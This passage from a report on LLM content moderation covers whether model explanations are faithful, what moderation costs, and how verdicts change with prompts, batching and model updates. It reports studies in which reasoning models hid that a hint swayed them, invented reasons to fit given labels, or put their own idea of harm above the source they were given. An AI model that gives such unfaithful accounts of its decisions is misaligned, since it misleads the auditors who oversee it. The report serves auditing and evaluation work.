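A model's explanation may not show how it reached its verdict, even when the verdict is right and the reviewer agrees. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of explainable hate speech detection, distinguishes plausibility (how believable an explanation is) from faithfulness (how well it reflects the model's decision process).

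The usual way to test faithfulness is to change the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes. In the landlord post, the rationale attributes the verdict to the sentence about the ambulance. A tester would delete that sentence and run the model again. If the rationale is faithful, the model should now allow the post. The tester would then restore the sentence and delete the landlord's note, which should leave the original verdict unchanged. If instead the verdict changes only when the note is deleted, the model was probably reacting to "break your legs", and the remarks about rules 3 and 4 had little to do with its verdict.

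*X-MuTeST* measures this in two ways. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the cited words are removed, and sufficiency is how well those words alone support the verdict. For example, if removing the ambulance sentence lowered confidence in a violation from 0.92 to 0.15, the verdict depended heavily on that sentence.

Testing a rationale by deleting the words it cites can mislead. A post with two threats still breaks the rules after a tester deletes one, so the verdict may stay the same even if the rationale correctly cited both. Deleting words can also leave a sentence so odd that the oddness affects the model's verdict. One failed test is therefore a reason to look more closely, but testers need many posts to judge a model.

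### Faithfulness in moderation tasks

In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) applied this method to seven models. They masked the words that each explanation quoted from a post and measured how much the model's estimated probability of hate speech changed. The score was the size of that change if the verdict was "hateful", and one minus that size if it was "not hateful". An explanation that quoted nothing or repeated the whole post scored zero. The table gives the results on HateXplain, a collection of English social media posts.

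| Model | Quotation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 76.6% |
| Llama 8B | 0.64 | 63.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.61 | 70.2% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.45 | 55.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 0.37 | 57.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.29 | 31.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 67.0% |

Mistral was more accurate than Llama, but either the words it quoted were much less related to its verdicts, or it often failed to quote suitable words. A platform that chose between them on accuracy alone would get the less reliable explanations. The Gemma results also did not improve steadily with model size. Most of these models are small and all are now old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

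Hu and Lee combined the quotation score with three other checks, such as whether the explanation named the group under attack, into an overall score. They then examined posts where a model's verdict differed from the dataset's label. Annotators with moderation experience preferred the model's verdict 74.8% of the time if its explanation had an overall score above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time otherwise. The score might help auditors decide which disputed labels to recheck. However, the annotators had read the explanations, and the higher-scoring ones may simply have persuaded them.

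When a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, a tester can also ask whether the reasoning affected the verdict. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two possibilities. Either the prompt influences the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer, or the prompt determines the answer directly and the reasoning has no effect on it.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found signs of the second in models that check chatbot conversations for harmful content. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same data with and without written reasoning, and the average F1 scores were nearly identical, at 81.35% and 81.42%. In another test, a reasoning model wrote new reasoning for the same conversations several times, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only about 5% of them.

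The verdicts could be stable even if the reasoning determined them, because sound reasoning about a clear case should reach the same conclusion every time. Na has stronger evidence from a simple classifier that read the model's internal state. The classifier's confidence that a conversation was harmful was 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end, so the model seems to have reached its verdict before writing the argument for it.

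Na tested models with one to three billion parameters on fixed categories of harm. The result may not hold for a large model that has to work through a long policy, and Na expects reasoning to help more when a decision takes several steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model's rationale may therefore be a less trustworthy account of why it made a decision when it removes an obvious slur than when it has to work through three exceptions.

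Some developers now separate the explanation from the verdict. In *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the main model reasons in internal states that people can't read. A second model writes an explanation from those states and the text of the conversation only when an auditor wants one, which avoids the expense of writing a rationale for every post. An LLM judged up to 87.73% of these explanations acceptable. But the second model was trained on condensed versions of existing rationales, so even an acceptable explanation may not reflect how the main model reached its verdict.

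### What reasoning models leave out

Most tests of larger models come from outside moderation. In a common design, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning shows this. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models in that study revealed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases. Training that rewarded correct answers raised this rate at first, but it soon levelled off.

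A moderation prompt may contain hints, such as the number of people who reported a post or the account's previous strikes. Suppose a model removes a post when the prompt mentions 40 reports and allows the same post when it mentions one. If the rationale discusses only the wording of the post, the reviewer cannot tell that the number of reports changed the decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested something similar by changing the labels attached to summaries that LLMs were judging. The models often made up reasons to fit the labels, though asking for more structured reasoning reduced the problem. The study covered only summaries and gave no margins of error.

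Models also leave things out of their explanations when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's reasoning omitted important parts of its decision. It also cites research in which leading models answered "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked the reverse.

In another case, the reasoning openly showed what the model was doing but could still mislead a reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models source material and tested whether they stuck to it. On one group of sources, Claude Sonnet's reasoning argued that the source was misinformation in 65.1% of cases, and the model then departed from it. Someone who had not seen the original instruction might have found this responsible. A reviewer who sees a rationale without the policy could be misled in the same way, because a model that applies its own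 idea of harm can sound as careful as one that applies the platform's rules.

The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted the answers to slightly different questions, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

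gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanations eliminated, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% would be a gain of 30%. It ranged from 11% to 37% across the models. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model, even a stronger one, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

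But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An auditor could look for the same inconsistency in moderation by changing the group that a post insults. If the policy protects both groups equally but the verdict changes, a rationale about neutral principles would be wrong.

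Judging an explanation's faithfulness by how sensible it sounds is risky. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what change to a text would reverse their own verdict. Larger models were better at this. Asking for a rationale first produced changes that were smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to reverse the verdict. A platform that picked its prompt by asking reviewers which explanations they liked could likewise end up with more sensible but less faithful explanations without noticing.

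### What "explainable" means in practice

An LLM moderator is explainable in the sense that people can read its reasons. Some formats also help reviewers. Accurate tags saved professional moderators some time, and highlights probably improved accuracy in Google's pilot, although the pilot's design leaves some doubt. Nobody has shown that free-text rationales generally give the true cause of a moderation verdict, and Na's results suggest that some don't.

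Platforms can't rely on model developers to establish whether a model's explanations are faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure and report faithfulness differently. A platform would in any case have to test the model with its own policy and posts.

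Stored rationales could still have helped in the Hyderabad newspaper case, where Meta could not explain why two reviewers made the same mistake. If a model had removed the post and written that the newspaper was praising the Taliban, auditors would at least have had a stated reason to test. They could have replaced the Taliban spokesman with an ordinary education official, or added "according to a spokesman", and run the model again to see which change made it allow the post.

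## What moderation with a language model costs

An LLM's verdict costs much less than a human reviewer's, but a platform still has to pay people to review the items that the model escalates, audit a sample of its other verdicts and hear appeals. Once models are cheap, the saving depends mostly on how much of this work remains.

### The cost of one item

The average cost of an item is

*C* = *m* + *e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)(*a* + *q*)·*h*

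where *m* is the price of a verdict from the model, *h* is the price of a human review and *e* is the share of items that the model escalates. The model settles the rest, but auditors recheck a share *a* of those verdicts and users appeal against a share *q*, and each recheck or appeal takes one human review. Without a model, the cost would simply be *h*.

Most of the numbers in this example come from Thomas and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the larger PaLM 2 model would cost $762 to check 50,000 comments against four policies in one prompt, or about 1.5 cents a comment. For a human verdict they used 8 cents, the per-item price of the data-labelling service SageMaker. In their live pilot, the model left 58.5% of reports for people to review. They don't give rates for audits and appeals, so the example uses assumed rates of 2% for audits and 1% for appeals.

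The model then costs 1.52 cents per item, reviews of escalated items cost 4.68 cents, and audits and appeals cost 0.10 cents. The total is 6.30 cents, a saving of 21%.

| Scenario | Cost per item | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 prices, 58.5% escalated | 6.30 cents | 21% |
| Model ten times cheaper | 4.93 cents | 38% |
| Free model | 4.78 cents | 40% |
| 2024 prices, 30% escalated | 4.09 cents | 49% |
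| Model ten times cheaper, 30% escalated | 2.72 cents | 66% |

In 2024, the smaller PaLM 2 model cost a tenth as much per character as the larger one and, with the best prompts, was 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate. After that first price cut, cheaper models would save little more. Reducing escalations by two percentage points would save as much as making the model free.

The example is rough because the $762 is for a prompt with four policies, while the pilot's prompt covered more than 20. The 8 cents is also uncertain, because it is right only if Snapchat's moderators, who spent about 18 seconds on a post, cost their employer $16 an hour.

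### Paying for the policy text

Thomas and colleagues also wrote that human ratings cost on the order of 100 times as much as an LLM's. In the example above, the ratio is only about five.

The larger figure comes from comparing 8 cents with 0.05 cents, a price for a thousand characters of text. The model in the example cost five times as much per character, and its prompt was about 6,100 characters long. Nearly all of the prompt was policy, since half of the comments had 59 characters or fewer, and a platform that moderates by prompt pays to process the policy again with every comment.

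Giving the model one policy at a time, with examples, raised the estimated cost by 49%, from $762 to $1,137. The increase was this small despite four times as many calls because each call contains only a quarter of the rules. This method adds 0.75 cents per comment, so at these prices it would pay for itself if the better accuracy reduced escalations by about ten percentage points.

### Mistakes, hard cases and testing

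The formula leaves out the cost of wrong verdicts. To include it, the platform can multiply the number of missed violations by the average harm each one does, do the same for wrongful removals, and add both to the bill.

For every 10,000 reports in the pilot, the filter would have closed about 49 violations that reviewers would have caught. At 2024 prices, it would have saved about $170, or $3.46 for each violation it missed. That might be a reasonable trade for spam, but not for credible threats. Most of the harm falls on users, so the platform's own accounts won't show the problem. The comparison assumes that the platform could otherwise afford to review every report.

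Escalated items may also take longer than average to review, because the filter removes the easy ones. If people needed 20% more time for an escalated report than for the average report in the old queue, the saving would fall from 21% to about 10%. The platform saves money only if it pays for fewer hours of review, as Meta has done by cutting staff. If it keeps the same hours, it gets more reviews but pays slightly more in total.

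Testing is a fixed cost, so it matters most to small platforms. The test described earlier needed about 38,400 labelled posts to measure recall, which would cost $3,072 at 8 cents a label. A platform that saves 1.7 cents per report would recover this after about 181,000 reports. A forum with 100 reports a day would take five years to get there, and it would have to test again whenever it changed the rule.

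More auditing is fairly cheap. Auditors who check 2% of the 4,150 closed reports in the example would look at 83 and find about one missed violation, too few to estimate recall. Checking 10% instead would add about 0.27 cents per report and reduce the saving from 21% to 18%.

### Did Tencent cut labour by 15.3%?

The Tencent paper *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* treats an increase in the share of posts that skip human review as an equal cut in labour costs. On the company's video platform, the existing system settled 13.5% of items without human review and the new method settled 28.8%. The paper reports this difference of 15.3 percentage points as a 15.3% reduction in the cost of manual review.

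People had been reviewing 86.5% of the items and would review 71.2% with the new method, which is 17.7% fewer reviews. If every review took the same time, the paper would therefore have understated the saving. On Tencent's social platform, the share of items handled without human review rose from 34.2% to 37.4%, so the number of reviews would fall by 4.9%, compared with the 3.2% that the paper reports.

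The reported 15.3% fall in labour on the video platform may be too high, because the model settles the items it is most confident about, and people probably decide many of those quickly too. If those items took reviewers half as long as the others, labour would fall by only 9.7%. The reported figure would be right if they took about 84% as long. The researchers ran the comparison offline, so they did not measure reviewers' hours.

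The extra automatic verdicts could also create work by increasing the number of appeals. On the social platform, the share of items the system automatically approved fell from 22.2% to 20.6%, while the share it automatically blocked rose from 12.0% to 16.8%. Users have more reason to appeal against a block than an approval.

Accuracy is the larger problem. The new method averaged 63.4% accuracy across Tencent's three review tasks, each of which had only two possible answers, compliant or non-compliant. It may be much more accurate on items where it is confident, but the paper gives no error rate for them. Any platform can settle more items automatically by lowering its confidence threshold, so a fair comparison would hold the error rate constant.

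### Human review of video

Video costs more to review than text. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos. The test used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, split equally among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers must avoid. Reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video. Their time cost $974, or 65 cents a video, about eight times Google's figure for a comment.

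| Reviewer | F1 | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | $56 | 3.8 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $28 | 1.8 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.90 | $28 | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | $25 | 1.7 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 0.86 | $459 | 31 cents |

All of these models are now old, but some of the lessons about cost still apply. GPT-4o cost 17 times as much as its smaller version and was no more accurate. The most expensive model was Llama, which anyone can download. The researchers ran it on a local machine and priced the running time at Google's rate for renting a high-end graphics processor. They suspect that the commercial services used their hardware more efficiently. A platform that runs its own model pays no fee to a provider, but it benefits only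 if it keeps its expensive processors busy.

Images accounted for $381 of the $419 spent on GPT-4o, but its F1 was 0.87 with or without them. Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.91 when video was included, but nearly all of the improvement was in the category of death, injury and conflict. A platform could save money by sending only text and transcripts for the categories where images add little.

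The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers. A senior colleague checked a sample of their verdicts to measure their accuracy, but the models were scored against the reviewers' own labels. A model could therefore be marked wrong for correctly judging a video that a reviewer had misjudged. For example, all six models recognised a clip of a fictional serial killer as violent, while the first reviewer did not. Reviewers' mistakes are probably too rare to explain the whole gap, and the models also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as when two took a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer" for drug content.

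Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the risky videos, and 84% of those it flagged were risky. If people had reviewed only the flagged videos, they would have watched about 64% of the total, and the cost would have fallen by 30% to about $680. The saving depends on how common violations are. More than half of the videos in this test were risky. If only 10% had been, people would have watched about 30%, and the saving would have been 64%, not counting audits and appeals.

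### Prices in late 2026

Models have become much cheaper since these studies. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 for high-volume tasks such as classification. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has the same prices, as Willison points out in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

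The new model costs a tenth as much per token as the previous Haiku, but it splits text into more tokens, about 30% more by Anthropic's estimate and 25% more in Willison's test, so the same text costs about 87% less. Prompts of over 100,000 tokens cost five times as much per token, which could affect a platform that includes long threads or a large archive of past decisions in its prompts.

Google's prompt of 6,100 characters would be roughly 2,000 tokens on Haiku 5.5. If the model wrote 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict, the price would be about 0.02 cents for the input and 0.01 cents for the output, together a fiftieth of the 2024 price. If the escalation rate stayed the same, the saving would rise from 21% to 40%.

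Prompt caching lowers the price further. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with the same text. The platform therefore has to put the policy first and anything that changes, such as the post or retrieved examples, after it. *Claude Haiku 5.5 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists cached input at $0.01 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price, which would bring the model's price in the example down to about 0.012 cents. Caching can also make a larger model affordable. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) lists cached input on Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens, the same as uncached input on Haiku.

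In a review queue, cutting the model's price further, from 0.03 to 0.012 cents, raises the saving by only about 0.2 percentage points. A platform could more usefully spend the money on a better model. A model that cost ten times as much as Haiku would pay for itself if it reduced escalations by about three and a half percentage points.

If a platform checked every new post, not just the reported ones, the model would cost about $300,000 a day for a billion posts without caching and $125,000 with it, compared with $15 million at the 2024 price. If it escalated one post in a thousand, human reviews at 8 cents each would cost $80,000 a day, so the model's price would matter more than escalation.

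Prices may continue to fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score and slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years.

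These figures may not apply to moderation. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which measures how well a model applies a written policy. Other estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found a 24.5-fold annual fall in price on one mathematics test but only a 3.2-fold fall on another. It also finds that running the most advanced models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they are larger and reason for longer. A platform satisfied with today's accuracy can therefore expect lower bills, but one that always moves to the newest model for its hardest cases may pay more.

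### Cascades

Prices have fallen, but Kath and colleagues consider large language models too slow and expensive for many large platforms to use on every post. They describe systems in which smaller models handle the clear cases first and pass only the ambiguous ones to a large model.

The delivery company DoorDash built such a cascade for its live chat, which carries millions of messages a day. It had been using an LLM for everything, which was expensive, according to Pereira's *SafeChat* (2026). Now fast internal models handle the obvious cases, and an LLM scores the harder ones on several scales. Pereira credits the new platform with fewer safety incidents and shorter delays.

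If the first model costs *m*₁ per item and passes a share *p* of items to a second that costs *m*₂, the average cost per item is *m*₁ + *p*·*m*₂. Thomas and colleagues suggest using a fast model to check each comment against all policies at once, then sending possible violations to a larger model with a separate prompt for each policy. At their 2024 prices, the first step would cost about 0.15 cents per comment with the smaller PaLM 2 model, and the second 2.27 cents. If a fifth of the comments reached the second step, the average would be 0.61 cents, 73% less than sending every comment to the larger model.

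The two models' misses add up, however. If the first model forwards 98% of violations to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Improving only the second model can't raise that above 98%.

The average delay can also be short even when some messages wait much longer. Suppose the first model takes 30 milliseconds and the second takes 1,000. If one message in ten needs both, the average delay is 130 milliseconds, but that message waits for more than a second. In live chat, the platform must either hold the message or show it before the second model finishes.

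### One verdict for many similar ads

Spammers and advertisers often post the same material many times, so a platform can review one copy and apply the verdict to the rest. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, used this approach on 400 million ad images collected over 30 days to find nudity and other sexual content that Google restricts.

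The system first selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or received a high score from an older model. It then removed inactive ads, duplicates and images it had already reviewed, and picked a varied sample of the rest. This left about 400,000 images for the LLM, a thousandth of the original number. The system then copied the LLM's verdicts to near-duplicates, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations, and used the labelled images to find candidates for the next round.

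At the text example's rate of 1.5 cents per item, 400 million reviews would cost about $6.1 million and 400,000 would cost about $6,100. Images are priced differently, but the ratio between the two totals would be the same.

The system may have missed violations that 400 million separate reviews would have found. Much of the reduction came from choosing which images to examine, and a new kind of violation from an account with a clean record might never reach the LLM. Qiao and colleagues found that the system labelled about twice as many images as an older model that did not use an LLM, with higher precision, and that it helped remove more than 15% of users' views of ads that broke this policy. They tested only one policy, and only on images.

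If the LLM misjudges an image, the system copies the mistake to every near-duplicate. Even a correct verdict could be wrong for a copy with a small difference, such as an added caption. Auditors should therefore first check verdicts that the system has copied to many ads or to ads with many views, because correcting one can fix thousands of decisions.

### Shorter reasoning and faster verdicts

Once a platform caches its policy, the model's output becomes the main expense. In the Haiku example, the 200 output tokens would account for about 80% of the model's price. Decision models, such as the two Mazzoni and Failla tested, avoid this expense by returning only a choice and a probability.

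Written reasoning also takes time. Liu and colleagues measured the delay for several models that check conversations with chatbots. The table shows four models with about 8 billion parameters. Each F1 score is an average over three tasks: spotting harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals.

| Model | Time to verdict | Extra time for an explanation | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 792 ms | None, as it writes its reasoning first | 84.0% |
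| ThinkGuard | 38 ms | 1,453 ms | 78.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 64 ms | Writes no explanation | 84.5% |
| RealGuard | 57 ms | 245 ms | 84.9% |

GuardReasoner generates about 269 tokens of reasoning per conversation. RealGuard, developed by Liu and colleagues, takes an average of 1.6 internal steps and reaches its verdict about 14 times faster. If auditors wanted explanations for a tenth of RealGuard's verdicts, the average time per verdict would be about 81 milliseconds. At that speed, a platform that rents processors by the hour could check many more conversations than with GuardReasoner for the same money.

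Qwen3Guard did almost as well without any reasoning, although the table shows the better of its two scores, and a stricter reading of its labels lowered the score to 82.8%. A small model trained to answer directly may be enough for simple categories of harm, which fits Na's finding that written reasoning barely changed accuracy. Tencent's model took only 6.3 milliseconds to process a text of about 300 tokens, but it ran on different hardware, so the times are not directly comparable. None of these tests used long policies with exceptions, where reasoning is more likely to be worth the extra time.

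A delay of a second or two matters little in a review queue, where human reviewers take much longer and posts may already have waited for hours. It matters more when a platform checks posts before publishing them, and a model like GuardReasoner would add most of a second to every message.

A model's reasoning setting can greatly change both price and delay. When Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the drawing took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents at the lowest setting, but took more than five minutes and cost 3.4 cents at the highest. A moderation verdict should need far less reasoning than a drawing, but users can't turn reasoning off in Haiku 5.5, so a platform has to check how much reasoning its own prompts produce. In the example based on Google's pilot, the filter stops saving money once a verdict costs more than 3.2 cents.

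## Inconsistent verdicts, model updates and deliberate evasion

An LLM can give different verdicts on the same post when the platform rewords the prompt, switches to another model or receives an update from the model's developer. Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change, so a platform that tracks only accuracy will miss many of these changes. Some users also write posts to mislead the model.

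### Small changes to the prompt

An LLM's answer depends on everything in the prompt, including punctuation and layout. Adding a bullet point may shift the probability of "violation" only slightly, but that is enough to reverse the verdict on a post near the threshold.

Palla and colleagues measured this by rewriting a policy in several styles while keeping its meaning as close as possible to the original. They tested GPT-4o-mini on the music platform's playlist requests and averaged five runs for each style. The model was right 78.90% of the time with a version that had altered punctuation and 78.97% with a more concise version, a difference well within chance. But its accuracy on individual categories of violation differed between the two versions, so it must have judged some requests differently.

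Palla and colleagues don't report how many answers changed between versions, and the number can't be worked out from the averages. Each version was wrong about 21% of the time, so the share of answers that went from right to wrong or back could be anywhere from almost none, if both versions were wrong about the same requests, to 42%, if they were wrong about entirely different ones.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, give the general formula for yes-or-no verdicts:

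share of verdicts that differ = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*e*₁₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates of the two prompts, and *e*₁₂ is the share of posts that both get wrong. Suppose each prompt gets 100 of 1,000 posts wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. Both prompts are 90% accurate, but they disagree about 120 posts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls this "prompt multiplicity".

Larger models were less sensitive to style in Palla and colleagues' tests. Even with the most capable models they tried, though, two versions with nearly the same average accuracy still differed by about five percentage points on hate speech.

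Newer models seem steadier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave models different amounts of Bluesky's policy, from one-line definitions to the full rules, and 95% to 96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same. But detailed rules roughly halved the share of randomly chosen posts that models flagged. Both results can hold because most posts are harmless. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under a short policy and only 40 of those 80 under the full one, it drops half its flags but changes only 4% of its verdicts.

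The wording of the post matters too. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite American consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then chose a remedy for each version. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites did change a fact that mattered, but the inconsistency persisted among those in which two independent models found no such change. Putting every complaint into one standard style before the decision did not make individual decisions more stable. In moderation, standardising the style could also remove the insult or threat that the model is supposed to judge.

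### Several posts in one prompt

A platform can save money by sending the policy once with a batch of posts and asking for a verdict on each. According to Xie and Alanwar, vendors recommend this for moderation that doesn't need to happen in real time. But the other posts in the batch, and the verdicts the model has already given, can influence each new verdict.

Xie and Alanwar asked five open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) to judge 2,000 social media comments in batches of 25. Shuffling the comments into new batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, while rewording the instruction or renaming the labels attached to the comments changed at most 6.5%. When four larger models (14 to 32 billion parameters) judged comments and graded students' answers, shuffling the batches changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

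Batching barely changed accuracy, which the researchers measured with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen harmless item. For the five smaller models, AUROC moved by no more than 0.033. Gemma 4's score rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835, although the model flagged 49% of comments presented one at a time and only 31% of those presented in batches. A platform that checked only AUROC would have missed this drop and approved the change.

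Small influences on the score can flip many verdicts because many posts lie near the threshold. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, with the threshold at the median score, a factor that accounts for 1% of the variation in scores flips 4.5% of verdicts, and one that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%. An influence one-tenth as large therefore still causes about a third as many flips.

For the same reason, averaging is an expensive remedy. Running every batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict cost nine times as much, yet more than half of the flips remained. The researchers recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and using prompt caching to avoid most of the extra cost. Batching may still suit easy decisions. When the task was telling favourable reviews from the rest, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

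### Different models, different verdicts

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on about 1.3 million artificial sentences, each combining the name of a group with a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. The systems were four general-purpose LLMs, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API. Each system scored the sentences for hate speech from 0 to 1. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, with GPT-4o at 0.57.

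These averages don't show how often the verdicts differed, because the systems flag content at different scores. OpenAI's moderation service appeared to flag anything above about 0.40, and Mistral's anything above 0.629. A score of 0.5 would therefore count as a violation on OpenAI's service but not on Mistral's.

Some gaps were too large for the thresholds to explain. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan a score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that Mistral's service reacted to the name of the group and OpenAI's to the sentiment of the sentence. The researchers deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech. A written policy could settle whether praising a hate group is a violation, so a platform that supplies a detailed one should see less disagreement.

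Training can push models toward opposite errors. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which some older models missed abuse, apparently because most of their training examples were harmless. Models trained on human feedback flagged too much, which the study attributed to training that encouraged caution. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, warn against attributing differences between models to safety training alone.

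Newer models still give different verdicts when they receive the same policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave several of them Bluesky's full policy. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, people judged 27 to be violations. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 posts, of which 18 were violations, and that GPT-5.6 flagged about 51, of which 16 were. Whether some acceptable posts were flagged would therefore have depended on which company's model Bluesky had bought.

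The researchers also asked models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness, and Qwen more often quoted the exceptions. These quotations may not be the real reasons for the verdicts, but a policy writer can use them to find the clauses that need work. The two researchers who reviewed these posts agreed on the better verdict only 40% of the time, so in many cases the policy probably allowed both readings.

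Telling a model to adopt a persona can have a similar effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave the same models different ideological personas. In one collection of hate speech, a model's personas did not all agree on between 41% and 48% of items. That share depends on how many personas the researchers compared, so it isn't the chance that any two would disagree. But it is a good reason to keep political or personal descriptions out of a moderation prompt.

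Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to reduce the differences. A majority vote would make the platform less dependent on one developer, but models can make the same mistake, and a vote won't settle a question that the policy leaves open. Platforms can also use disagreement to choose posts for human review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses five prompts and tests whether disagreement among a model's answers identifies posts that human annotators disagree on.

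A model's stated confidence may be a poor way to find those posts. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a decision model was sometimes very confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided human raters. Splitting the judgment into many small questions and looking for conflicting answers was a more reliable way to find these comments. The model's confidence was still better for deciding which automatic actions were risky enough to send to a person. A platform may therefore need to use conflicting answers to find unclear rules and confidence to prevent serious mistakes.

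### Changes over time

A platform that rents a model through the internet does not control when the model changes, and the developer may not announce every change. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to detect such changes from outside. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, such as gun policy and religion, and translated them into Chinese. At regular intervals, the system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the passages and recorded any refusals. It also submitted the passages to OpenAI's moderation service.

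Refusals were rare, at 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, but their pattern changed during the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel in August, and GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had not announced either change. Dai and colleagues note that both coincided with political events, which they offer as a starting point for investigation without claiming to know the cause. The system also detected a change that OpenAI had announced, as GPT-5 refused fewer passages than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

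The study mostly monitors how LLMs moderate their own answers, so its refusal rates don't measure how often a platform would have removed posts. The test of OpenAI's moderation service is closer to platform moderation. But a model that suddenly refuses to repeat an encyclopedia article on abortion might also judge users' posts about abortion differently.

Platforms can avoid surprise updates by running a downloaded model, which stays the same until someone replaces it. But its training data becomes outdated. For example, if a policy forbids praise for people who carry out attacks and a new attack takes place after training ends, the model may mistake a post praising the attacker by first name for a compliment to a friend. It may also misread new slang and old words that have acquired a hostile meaning. Policy writers can add the name or word to the prompt, but only after someone has noticed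 it. Retrieving past decisions can also help, provided reviewers are still making new ones.

Sooner or later, most platforms also have to replace a model, as users of Perspective API must do now.

### Rerunning a fixed test

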